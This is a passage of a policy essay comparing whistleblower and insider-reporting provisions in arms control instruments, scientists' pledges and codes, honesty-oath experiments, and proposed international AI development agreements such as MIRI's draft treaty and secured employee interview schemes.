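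Some states have accepted stronger duties. The Council of Europe's Civil Law Convention on Corruption of 1999 requires members to provide appropriate protection for employees who report suspected corruption in good faith. A European Union directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas including nuclear safety, but it does not override national rules on classified information. A covert weapons programme would almost certainly be classified, so this exception covers most of what an insider could report.

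The closest protection in force for people who report their own state is in a 2002 protocol to the UN Convention against Torture. The protocol, which has more than 90 parties, lets an international committee visit prisons and other places of detention. It forbids officials to punish a person or organisation for giving the committee information, "whether true or false". This clause is close to the one Clark and Sohn drafted for disarmament, and it protects honest mistakes better than most proposals for weapons treaties do. It weakens the objection that no government would agree to let its citizens report its crimes to an outside body. But a prison guard who describes a beating reveals nothing a rival army could use, so governments would resist the same wording much harder in a weapons treaty. They would also want some penalty for people who invent stories.

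### Which instruments punish and which protect

| Instrument | Must states prohibit or punish? | Duty on individuals to report | Protection for people who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Art. IV | Prohibit and prevent | None | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Art. VII | Penal legislation, including for nationals abroad | None | None |
| Test-Ban Treaty, Art. III (not in force) | Prohibit, including for nationals abroad | None | None |
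| Mine Ban Treaty, Art. 9 | Penal sanctions | None | None |
| Resolution 1540 | Effective laws, against non-state actors only | None | None |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty, Art. 5 | Penal sanctions | None | None |
| Convention against Corruption | Criminal offences | None; states "consider encouraging" reports | States "shall consider" it |
| Protocol to the Convention against Torture | Not its subject | None | Binding |
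| Harvard Sussex draft | Prosecute or extradite | None | None |
| Model Nuclear Weapons Convention (proposal) | Criminal offences | Yes | Yes, with asylum |
| "Rotblat clause" (proposal) | Left to the rest of the treaty | Yes | Yes |

None of the six weapons instruments that states or the Security Council have adopted protects a person who reports a violation or obliges anyone to report one. All six require states to prohibit the activity they cover, but only three expressly require penalties for breaking the central ban. Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt and enforce effective laws, but mentions criminal or civil penalties only for breaches of export controls.

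A government could protect its own witnesses without a new treaty. Article 5 of the nuclear prohibition treaty calls for "legal, administrative and other measures" to prevent and suppress violations, which is broad enough to cover a reporting law. Any of the 75 members could write one into its national statute, name the IAEA or another outside body as a lawful recipient, and exempt such reports from its secrecy laws.

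## What scientists' pledges have asked people to do

Scientists can promise to report violations without waiting for a treaty or statute. They have written pledges and professional codes for decades, but most ask people to stay out of certain work, and only a few ask anyone to report it. An abstention pledge is a promise not to take part in a given kind of work, while a reporting pledge is a promise to report any breach of a named rule that the signer witnesses.

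Both kinds include public and private pledges. Some could take effect only once enough other people have signed. A professional body may enforce a pledge, or keeping it may be left to the signer's conscience.

### Promises to stay out

In spring 1985 the US government was recruiting academics for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles, known as "Star Wars". Scientists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge. In the wording reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and hoped to turn the public and Congress against the programme. *A Commendable Stand* (1985), in The Harvard Crimson, reported that the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses by October. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed,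 with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Eight computer scientists at Berkeley made a similar promise in *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985).

Other pledges dealt with weapons of mass destruction. In the 1980s the Council for Responsible Genetics, an American group concerned with biotechnology, asked biologists and chemists to promise not to work knowingly on chemical or biological warfare agents. About a decade after the Cold War, four American groups sponsored the Los Alamos Study Group's *Pledge to Renounce Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Its signers also gave up any research that they had "reason to believe" others would use for such weapons. To keep that promise, scientists have to ask what their work is for, and those who ask are more likely to recognise a violation,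 though the pledge doesn't require them to tell anyone about it.

The Student Pugwash pledge is broader. Signers promise not to use their education for "any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment" and to consider the ethics of their work before they act. Thousands of students signed it in the 1990s and 2000s, according to Student Pugwash USA's *The Pugwash Pledge*.

Rotblat wanted scientists to refuse weapons work and to expose it. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, he urged whistleblowing and read out an appeal by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe asked scientists everywhere to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Rotblat then suggested a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists. But *The social conscience of scientists* (Rotblat, 1999) recommended the Student Pugwash pledge for graduating students, and that pledge does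 not mention reporting.

He added that the pledge would be incompatible with a career related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This is a problem for societal verification, because people who refuse such careers can't witness what happens in a weapons laboratory. Suppose a secret project needs 20 people. Six are conscientious enough to have a 5 per cent chance each of reporting it in a given year, and the other 14 have a 0.1 per cent chance each. The chance of at least one report within a year is about 28 per cent. If the six stay away and people like the other 14 replace them, it falls to about 2 per cent.

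The X-ray laser, one of the weapons proposed under SDI, is an example of what insiders can reveal. According to Physics World's *Nobel prize winner calls for ethics oath*, the astronomer Martin Rees said that the laser's failure would never have come to light if scientists had not told Congress. Thousands of academics had refused SDI money, but as outsiders they could not have provided that information.

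Wolpert, a British biologist, objected to Rotblat's oath on other grounds. He argued that, taken literally, it would forbid any scientist to work for the army or the defence industry. He asked whether anyone would have praised Western scientists for refusing to build the atomic bomb if Germany had then built one and won the war. He thought elected representatives should decide how to use scientific knowledge, and scientists should make their work and its possible applications public. This is a serious objection to a general promise to abstain from certain work, but a much weaker one to a promise to report treaty violations. An elected government that has joined a treaty has already decided to forbid the work, and a secret programme hides it from the public.

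### Codes that mention reporting

Some professional codes ask scientists to report treaty violations. A biosecurity statement from IAP (2005), a network of science academies then called the InterAcademy Panel, says that scientists who become aware of violations of the Biological Weapons Convention should raise their concerns with "appropriate people, authorities and agencies". More than 60 academies endorsed it, including those of the United States, Russia and China. Wain-Hobson, in *Do no harm, 1*, calls the statement "virtually unknown to biologists", although he cites no survey.

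The Hague Ethical Guidelines of 2015 contain a similar request to chemists. Germany proposed the guidelines, and 33 chemistry practitioners agreed on the text that September, according to OPCW's *Report of the Second Workshop on Ethical Guidelines* (2015). The accountability section, reprinted in OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2025), states that chemists should report any misuse of chemicals, knowledge, equipment or facilities to "the relevant authorities". This works if someone steals a drum of solvent, but not if the government itself runs a weapons plant. The guidelines don't name a body abroad that chemists could report to, and they offer no protection to those who report.

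Individuals do not sign the Hague guidelines. The drafters meant them as material for the codes of companies, universities and chemical societies, and agreed at the workshop that anyone who intended to use a code would have to write their own text. A working chemist therefore receives the request to report mainly if an employer or society copies it into its own code.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 ask scientists to know the law, manage risks, train their staff and advocate peaceful uses of biology, but not to report weapons violations. Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the ten guidelines after discussions among scientists from 21 countries, and China's ambassador to the United Nations circulated them to the General Assembly (Zhang 2021, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*). An earlier draft code,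 in China and Pakistan's *Proposal for the development of a model code of conduct* (2016), had no duty to report weapons violations either, although it asked academics to denounce research misconduct publicly. IAP endorsed the Tianjin guidelines even though its own 2005 statement had asked for more. The drafters may have left reporting out to keep governments' support, but this is a guess.

Signed promises to report are rarer. In 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins signed a promise to report "unethical or concerning research practices", among other commitments, according to *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*. That wording covers far more than treaty violations, but each signer has to judge what counts as concerning.

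| Pledge or code | Abstain or report | Public or private | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDI pledge (1985–86) | Abstain | Public | Conscience |
| Council for Responsible Genetics (1980s) | Abstain | Public | Conscience |
| Student Pugwash (1990s on) | Abstain | Signer's choice | Conscience |
| Rotblat's proposed oath (1999) | Abstain | Public, at graduation | Universities, if they adopted it |
| IAP statement (2005) | Both | No individual signers | National academies |
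| Hague guidelines (2015) | Report | No individual signers | Professional bodies that adopt them |
| Tianjin guidelines (2021) | Neither; general good conduct | No individual signers | Institutions that adopt them |
| Protein designers (2024) | Report, among other promises | Public | Conscience |

None of these texts makes a person's promise depend on how many others sign. Such a condition would make sense for a pledge to abstain from work. A laboratory can usually replace one physicist who refuses, so the physicist may lose a job and change nothing. Early signers would avoid that risk if their promise took effect only once, say, 60 per cent of their department had agreed. Reporting needs such a condition less, because one witness may be enough. A frightened witness might still prefer an office that kept each statement sealed until a second person described the same violation. This would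 cause delay, and in a small programme there might never be a second person.

Scientists' pledges have also had weak professional backing. A medical regulator can stop a doctor from practising, but most scientists need no licence. Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999) reports that Rotblat admitted his pledge would hardly be binding. In 1970 Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley, required students in one of his classes to take an oath that science should not harm people. The university's chancellor formally reprimanded him, according to UC Davis' *Some Pledges for Scientists and Engineers*.

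### Does promising in advance change what people do?

Supporters of pledges hope that people who have thought about a decision beforehand will find it easier to resist pressure later. Student Pugwash USA argues that with enough thought in advance, doing the right thing "will be your only possible decision". The most closely related large body of evidence comes from experiments on honesty oaths, in which people promise to tell the truth before they have a chance to profit from lying.

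The biggest study of honesty oaths is by Zickfeld and colleagues (2024), *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which they could make real money by evading a tax. Some players took one of 21 oaths, which 44 researchers had proposed and selected, and others took none. Ten of the oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no significant effect. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, so intuition is a poor guide to wording a new pledge.

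Smaller experiments have had mixed results. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, signing a truth-telling oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56 to 41 per cent, but the evidence for this overall drop was weak (p = 0.070 on a one-sided test). The oath reduced lies that hurt the other player much more than it reduced lies that benefited both players. This matters for reporting because silence about a colleague's violation often benefits both the colleague and the person who keeps quiet.

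*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a smaller effect across a series of studies. An effect of that size would reduce the share of people who cheat from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent. In one of the studies the oath increased dishonesty, and earlier work had often found no effect, especially outside the laboratory.

These experiments offer little support for the idea that an early promise is better than a late one. In one study in the series, changing when people took the oath made no difference. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* reports that people do not fill in a form more honestly if they sign it at the top, contrary to a well-known idea. However, the delays in these studies were short, whereas a scientist might spend years preparing for a decision.

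All of these tasks are very different from reporting an employer. The participants made promises about their own honesty and kept or broke them soon afterwards, with only small sums at stake. Nobody threatened their jobs or families. A weapons scientist would have to act against other people, perhaps ten years after signing, and would probably have sworn an oath of secrecy too. If oaths influence behaviour, the secrecy oath may do so as well, and the employer can renew it every year.

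As a rough guide, if a reporting pledge raised the odds of reporting by as much as the oaths in the smaller series lowered the odds of cheating, an insider with a 1 per cent chance of reporting in a given year would have a chance of about 1.26 per cent. For a group of 20 such insiders, the chance of at least one report within a year would rise from 18 to about 22 per cent. That would be a modest gain for an inexpensive measure, and much less than legal protection might achieve.

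### What a list of names tells colleagues and employers

A pledge can also show people that others agree with them. When most of a physics department has signed, a junior member can refuse the money without feeling like a crank. This could explain why the SDI pledge spread from two campuses to more than 40 within months, but the organisers may simply have kept contacting more campuses.

Signatures are a poor measure of opinion, though. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of SDI, commissioned a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Physics Today reports that those polled considered the programme a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 per cent. The pledge ruled out taking SDI money even for that research. So a department where most people had signed could give a misleading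 idea of what physicists elsewhere thought.

Insiders may wrongly believe that all their colleagues support a secret programme, so even an anonymous count of those who have signed a pledge could be useful to them. The count would have to cover a group large enough that managers could not guess who had signed.

A public list also shows an employer that some of its staff may talk. Supporters hope that an employer who cannot rely on silence will decide not to cheat. But the employer could give the secret work to people who have not signed, which would make a report less likely, just as refusals to join do. This is harder if nearly everyone with the necessary skills has signed, so a public reporting pledge protects best when it covers most of a small profession. If fewer people have signed, a private promise filed with an outside body may be safer, although the employer would then get no warning.

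American officials responded unfavourably to critics of military research. In July 1985 Donald Hicks, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told senators that he was not keen on giving the department's money to outspoken opponents of its aims, even for basic research. Simon Worden, an SDI official, later said that the programme had taken note of the signers' "strong feelings". But he believed that only a small percentage of technical and engineering people had signed, and pointed out that very little SDI research was basic research.

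### Cheap signatures and missing signers

Many SDI signers gave up money they would never have sought. APS's *Interface with the Public*, a discussion of research ethics, asks whether it would be misleading for a new graduate student to sign if the student's adviser already has a grant from another source. It also notes that scientists who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently. Signing was a way to tell Congress and the public what they thought. A signature can do that even if the signer gives up nothing, but it is much weaker evidence of what the signer would do under pressure.

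Student Pugwash USA has since made its pledge more demanding. People who want to take it now complete eight to ten hours of study and submit an essay or similar project, and the organisation returns work that shows too little commitment. This should screen out casual signers, though it probably also means fewer people sign. Even an easy pledge does not always attract many people. British Pugwash's *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath* asks for little more than a name and an email address, and its counter shows 53 signers.

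As Worden's remark about engineers suggests, the people closest to restricted work have the most to lose by signing. When about a dozen scientists organised opposition to SDI at industrial and government laboratories in 1986, they circulated a letter to Congress instead of a pledge. Laboratory staff had little control over where their funding came from, so promising to refuse SDI money might have meant promising to resign. A reporting pledge would suit them better because they could keep their jobs unless they saw a violation, though they would still have to worry about how their managers would react to their signing.

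Nobody regularly checks whether signers keep their promises. Student Pugwash USA says it may contact people a year later to ask whether the pledge has changed what they do, but it relies on their answers. Outsiders could check an abstention pledge against published grants and job titles, but they couldn't detect a broken reporting pledge while the violation stayed secret. If the programme were later discovered, investigators could compare its staff list with the list of signers and ask any who had known about the violation why they said nothing.

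## Insider reporting in proposed international AI agreements

Several proposed international AI agreements would have insiders report violations. They rely on private interviews, legal protection and asylum rather than pledges. No government has adopted any of them, but some are detailed enough to compare with the older disarmament schemes.

One of the strictest proposed agreements comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance team, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would apply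 only to new training, so people could keep using the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

The agreement would require anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored data centre. It would also restrict research into better training methods, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites.

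Other proposals are less restrictive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. One rule it discusses would require developers, before releasing a new model widely, to test whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction.

These rules are hard to check from outside because satellites cannot show what chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that widely installing hardware to check this could take one to three years of intense effort.

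Forbidden research would be harder still to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models needed fewer than eight top-end chips to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. The researchers who ran the experiments would know about them, so insider reports may be needed most for this kind of violation, even though there might be only a few people who could make them.

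### Who would know

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. These make up personnel-based verification, which relies on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. Interviewees may unintentionally reveal a violation through inconsistent answers. Intelligence agencies can look for sources without the other country's permission.

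Different violations would have different witnesses. The table condenses a longer list by Baker and colleagues.

| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| A false declaration about a known AI project | Researchers and engineers on the project; officials and managers who ordered the deception; specialists who defeated the monitoring equipment |
| Secret work in a known data centre | All of these kinds of people; staff who manage the data centre's computers |
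| A hidden data centre | Researchers, officials and specialists, as above; builders, maintenance workers and guards; suppliers of chips and power; finance, purchasing and legal staff |

A hidden data centre has the most varied witnesses, including many who work for other companies. But an electrician may not know that a building full of computers breaks a treaty, and a guard may know only that it is secret. Fewer people would witness a false declaration, but they would understand the violation better.

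Insiders could also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers. A hardware specialist told the researchers that changing the design of an existing chip normally requires several people to sign off and leaves a paper trail. To put a secret weakness into a chip, a government would have to recruit or deceive some of those people.

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in published reports on three models to show how many people AI projects involve. They found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The companies called 85, 222 and 712 of these people "core" contributors, respectively. The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the GPT-4 figure leaves out Microsoft, which supplied the computers. The lists also probably omit many builders and suppliers.

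These were open commercial projects, with no need to keep their teams small. Scher and colleagues list several Chinese models with fewer than 200 contributors each. They also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to build a leading model. If each insider had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting in a given year, the leak formula would put the chance of exposure at about 25 per cent for a project of 287 people and about 14 per cent for one of 150. The number of insiders would fall further if AI did more of the research.

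### How the secured visits would work

An employee who wants to report a violation may be on camera at work and using a computer that the government has tampered with. Ordinary encryption does not protect against either, so Baker and colleagues suggest that employees report in person.

1. The verifier would secure a building near the developer's offices. The verifier could be another government or a joint body.
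2. The developer would have to send relevant employees there regularly. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not reveal who had reported something.
3. Inside, employees could check what their employer had declared about work they knew. They could also report a violation directly.
4. The verifier would follow up on their information and pay any reward only after confirming it independently.

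The visits would be practical for an AI developer but not for every company in the supply chain. If 500 employees each had a half-hour interview four times a year, the interviews would take 1,000 hours, perhaps a year's work for one interviewer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, has around 100,000 employees and would need about 200 interviewers. The verifier would therefore have to choose whom to see, and a dishonest employer might leave the people who knew most off its staff list. The verifier could check the list against publications and social media, and test whether visitors had the knowledge their jobs required.

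Having employees check their company's declarations is useful because they can help without knowing that anyone has broken the agreement. For example, an engineer who spent four months on a training run would notice if the company declared that it had lasted six weeks, even if they knew nothing about the treaty's limits.

The company would put its declaration on a computer in a supervised room. Representatives of both sides would be present, but neither could see the screen. The verifier would take only a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if the files change. By comparing fingerprints, the verifier could check that the company had shown its staff the same declaration it made elsewhere, without learning what was in it.

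To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on what employees could disclose. Employees could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but could not hand over the model, its data or its code. Both sides would also agree on the questions, so that employees could tell their employer if the verifier had pressed them for commercial secrets. This safeguard is also a risk to employees, because an employer who asks what the verifier wanted to know can easily ask what they answered. A frightened employee may think the employer could find out some other way, even if it couldn't.

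An undeclared project would send no visitors. The verifier might still hear about it from a supplier or someone who had been asked to join, but the regular visits work best for companies the verifier already knows about.

### How well it might work

Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes "unclear", because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. They acknowledge that a government might divide up the work and choose its staff so carefully that every accomplice would lie. They also claim that each of the six layers could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented, which is hard to reconcile with these doubts. The doubts are better supported than the claim, since nobody has tried the secured visits.

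The three personnel-based layers may also fail together. If each missed half of all violations, and they failed independently, only one violation in eight would escape all three. But a government that hired only loyal people and threatened their families would make its staff less likely to report violations or slip up in an interview, and harder for a foreign agency to recruit. In the worst case, the three layers together would catch no more than one of them alone. Intelligence gathering is partly independent of the other two layers, because intercepting messages and hacking do not require anyone to cooperate.

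Earlier work was more optimistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as "likely to be effective". It rates both as highly feasible and ready in less than a year, while many of the technical methods it lists would take one to six years. But it assumes that governments strongly support the agreement. The rating shows that a reporting office needs no new invention, which is an advantage in an emergency, but an office can be open for years without receiving a useful report.

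Insiders can help check rules that are too vague for instruments to check. A sensor might show that a company used too many chips, but only its staff could say whether managers had ignored a promised safety review.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, classified whistleblowing as a method that one country can use without another's permission. They counted local residents, as well as employees and contractors, among the possible witnesses. They noted that a determined government might stop employees from contacting a verifier, and suggested regular in-person meetings, an idea they credit to Baker. Such meetings need the other government's consent, so a country cannot use the best remedy for this weakness on its own.

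Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a precedent. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information helps it collect. In 2016 the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and the three people who had exposed it later received $83 million in awards. The case shows that large rewards can accompany valuable reports, but these people were helping their own country's regulator against a company. A treaty body would need its own money for rewards, unless it could fine the government that broke the agreement.

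Harack and colleagues are the most sceptical of insider reporting. They argue that a government can hide a violation from the employees who meet the verifier, assign only loyal people to it, or privately threaten employees' relatives. The government cannot prove that it has done none of these things, and the verifier cannot easily find out. Harack and colleagues expect whistleblowing to help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in free societies, but not with armed forces or secret government projects. They would rather track chips, which are easier to count than all the people who might know a particular fact.

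They also discuss an extreme way to protect secrets, in which each visitor would give only a yes or no answer and the verifier would see only the totals. This would protect both the employer's secrets and the witness's identity, but the verifier would learn very little. If 300 people answered and one in a hundred said yes by mistake or out of spite, the verifier would expect three false alarms, and a single true report would raise the total to four. Without knowing what anyone had seen, the verifier could not tell whether a total of four included a true report.

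Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on certain AI research, and puts whistleblowers first among the eight aimed at covert projects. In an informal ranking, Scher judges that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective means of finding such projects. For companies that have declared themselves, Scher prefers automated checks of their code and of how people use their models.

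Both views can be right, since insiders may be the best available source on a secret military project and still be unreliable. The apparent consensus in favour of whistleblowers comes from a small group of authors. Scher wrote or co-wrote four of the six works discussed here, including the sceptical one, whose authors do not all endorse everything in it.

Two of Scher's other suggestions would support whistleblowing. At least five employees from different parts of a company could regularly sign a statement that it was doing no forbidden research. These statements would cost little and make it harder for one manager to deceive the verifier, but Scher thinks they would fail against a highly competent government. World leaders could also declare publicly that secret AI work was a serious offence even if a superior ordered it. A reluctant engineer could then quote the declaration to a manager.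 Szilard's fictional Soviet leader made a similar announcement about hidden bombs.

### Article X of the draft treaty

The MIRI draft has the fullest legal protection for AI whistleblowers. Article X covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with important information about an actual or planned violation. They must act in good faith and give credible information. The article also protects relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of the report.

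The agreement would forbid governments to dismiss, prosecute, threaten or imprison whistleblowers, or to restrict their movement. Contracts that forbid reporting would have no legal force. Member countries would have to provide whistleblowers and their families with asylum, travel documents and a safe route out. Punishing a whistleblower, or revealing a protected name without authority, would itself violate the agreement.

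The asylum clause has precedents. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 American law that allowed up to a hundred defectors a year to settle in the United States with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Under both laws, the United States was admitting people it wanted. The draft would require a government to let its own citizens leave after they had exposed its secrets, which is much harder to enforce.

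The draft does not promise financial rewards. According to the paper, countries could add them, but this might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

The protection of witnesses' identities also has a serious flaw. Article X requires the treaty's technical body to protect these identities and reveal them only when strictly necessary. But a later paragraph requires the body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, this would send a Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese laboratory to the Chinese government. The drafters could fix this with one sentence exempting witnesses' identities. Another version, published online as *Article X*, does not include the sharing paragraph.

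After a credible report, the coalition could demand an inspection, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours. However, the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The online version requires only a majority. Both versions also let the inspected country approve the inspectors, which could cause delay unless the two sides had agreed on a list beforehand.

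Even a strong right to inspect may go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

False reports could be more dangerous under the MIRI draft than under most earlier schemes, because a country with "credible evidence" that somebody was trying to build superintelligent AI could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Governments can mistake a plausible story for a reliable one, as they did with Curveball's inventions. Article X requires good faith, but gives little guidance on how to test a report and sets no penalty for deliberate lies. An agreement that allows military action needs much stricter rules for judging evidence than one that leads only to an inspection.

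### Comparison with Rotblat's scheme

The AI designs deal with several problems that Rotblat left open, but they give ordinary citizens a smaller part.

| | Rotblat's scheme | Secured visits | Draft Article X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would report | Every citizen, with scientists especially alert | Mainly employees doing relevant work | Anyone with important information |
| Duty to report | Yes | Developers must send staff, but reporting is voluntary | No |
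| Anonymous reports | Disregarded | Possible; the visits hide reporters from their employer | Allowed |
| Reward | Expenses, and occasionally more | Possible, after confirmation | Left open |
| Who receives reports | A United Nations agency | The verifier | The treaty's technical body or a member country |

The secured visits come closest to addressing both Rotblat's fear of hoaxes and a witness's need for anonymity. The verifier meets the witness in the secured building and can ask questions, which provides most of what Rotblat wanted from a named report. The witness still has some protection, because the employer sees only that the employee went on a routine visit. A flood of hoaxes would also be difficult to arrange, since each would require a real employee to lie in person.

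Article X allows anonymous reports without a meeting. This would help a supplier or a frightened technician who had no visit scheduled, but hoaxes would again be a problem unless inspectors followed up only the tips they could check.

Concentrating on selected staff makes sense because most members of the public could not tell whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and an office that invited everyone to report might spend its time on rumours. But selection works badly when the verifier does not know whom to select, as with a hidden project. Electricians, lorry drivers and neighbours would then be useful witnesses, and under Rotblat's scheme they would have known where to report. An AI agreement could include them at little cost by combining visits for specialists with a public reporting office.

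Article IX of the MIRI draft resembles Rotblat's register of people able to build a bomb. It suggests that the treaty body could monitor the employment of researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or were working on related ones. The online version, *Article IX*, also proposes monitoring their "whereabouts".

Relatively few people have the relevant skills, which makes insider reporting more practical. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, although about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Some specialities are much smaller. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had only 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, whose skills a government might need to defeat monitoring devices. A verifier could offer most of them a chance to talk.

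But Rotblat expected scientists to watch over their own profession, while the MIRI draft would give much of this work to governments. Researchers may be less willing to report a violation to authorities who already monitor their employment and movements. A government could also use the list to find critics, and Scher warns that bad actors could use some of these methods for political repression. Monitoring employment would be easier to defend than monitoring movements, and would probably reveal most of what Rotblat's register was meant to show.

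None of the proposed AI agreements discussed here makes reporting a general duty for individuals. This avoids punishing people who stay silent because they are afraid or unsure of what they saw. It also removes Rotblat's main answer to the charge of disloyalty, that an informant was only doing what the law required. The compulsory visits partly replace that defense, because the employer instructs the employee to go to the verifier.

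### What rivals would have to accept

The United States would have to let a body that included or answered to Chinese officials secure a building near its leading AI companies, and send researchers there to talk without the government listening. China would have to do the same. Both would have to exempt these reports from their secrecy laws. Under the MIRI draft, each country would also have to let the other shelter its citizens who had exposed a violation.

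Either government could reasonably fear that the building would become a place to recruit spies. The CIA first approached Chang, its informant in Taiwan's nuclear programme, about fifteen years before he began meeting its officers regularly. The secured visits could give a rival private meetings with hundreds of people like him. Agreed questions and interviewers from neutral countries would reduce this risk, but a short conversation is enough to find out who is unhappy or in debt.

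Asylum creates another difficulty, because a country that received a defecting engineer would gain a witness and might also gain an employee who knew its rival's best methods. Harack and colleagues mention a neutral third country as a possible refuge. This would be better than asylum in a rival state for both the government losing the engineer and the engineer, who would look less like a traitor.

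Harack and colleagues think states would never accept thorough interviews about matters central to their security, because the people interviewed might reveal unrelated secrets. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement lacks political support. Baker and colleagues reply that a severe shock can change what rivals will accept, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for the United States and the Soviet Union. But even after that crisis, neither superpower invited the other to interview its weapons scientists in private.

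Rivals would probably accept the visits most readily at commercial AI companies, particularly if the visits covered only a few agreed questions. They would be much less likely to allow them at military laboratories, so a government that wanted to cheat could move the forbidden work into the armed forces. But it would have to transfer researchers, obtain chips and perhaps divert electricity, and some of the people left at the companies would notice. They could report this at the next visit, even if they did not know what their former colleagues were building.

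## Pledges and collective statements by AI staff

No international agreement yet restricts the development of advanced AI, so AI staff cannot promise to report violations of one. Many have signed collective statements about the risks of their work, and one proposal asks them to pause that work if enough colleagues agree, but none of these texts commits anyone to report violations.

### What staff have signed

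In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the ban covered even criticism based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms.

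The next month Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. According to Computer Weekly, they also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They accepted that such people should not release confidential information unnecessarily. The signers made no promises themselves, so they remained free not to speak.

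*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, proposes a pledge that would require much more of its signers. If at least N employees at each leading laboratory signed, all the signers would stop working on more capable AI for at least K months. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The author left N and K open and wanted to survey staff about what they would accept. A website would then check where signers worked, keep their names secret until enough people had signed, and publish running totals without naming the laboratories.

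The author suggested seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The stoppage would begin only if every one of them reached N signers. The post gives an imaginary tally of 27, 98 and 125 signers at three organisations. If N were 50, all 250 people would stay at work because the smallest group was 23 short. If each of the seven laboratories had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching N, the chance of a stoppage would be about one in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Signers could also lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. In May this abstention pledge was still a proposal, with nothing yet to sign.

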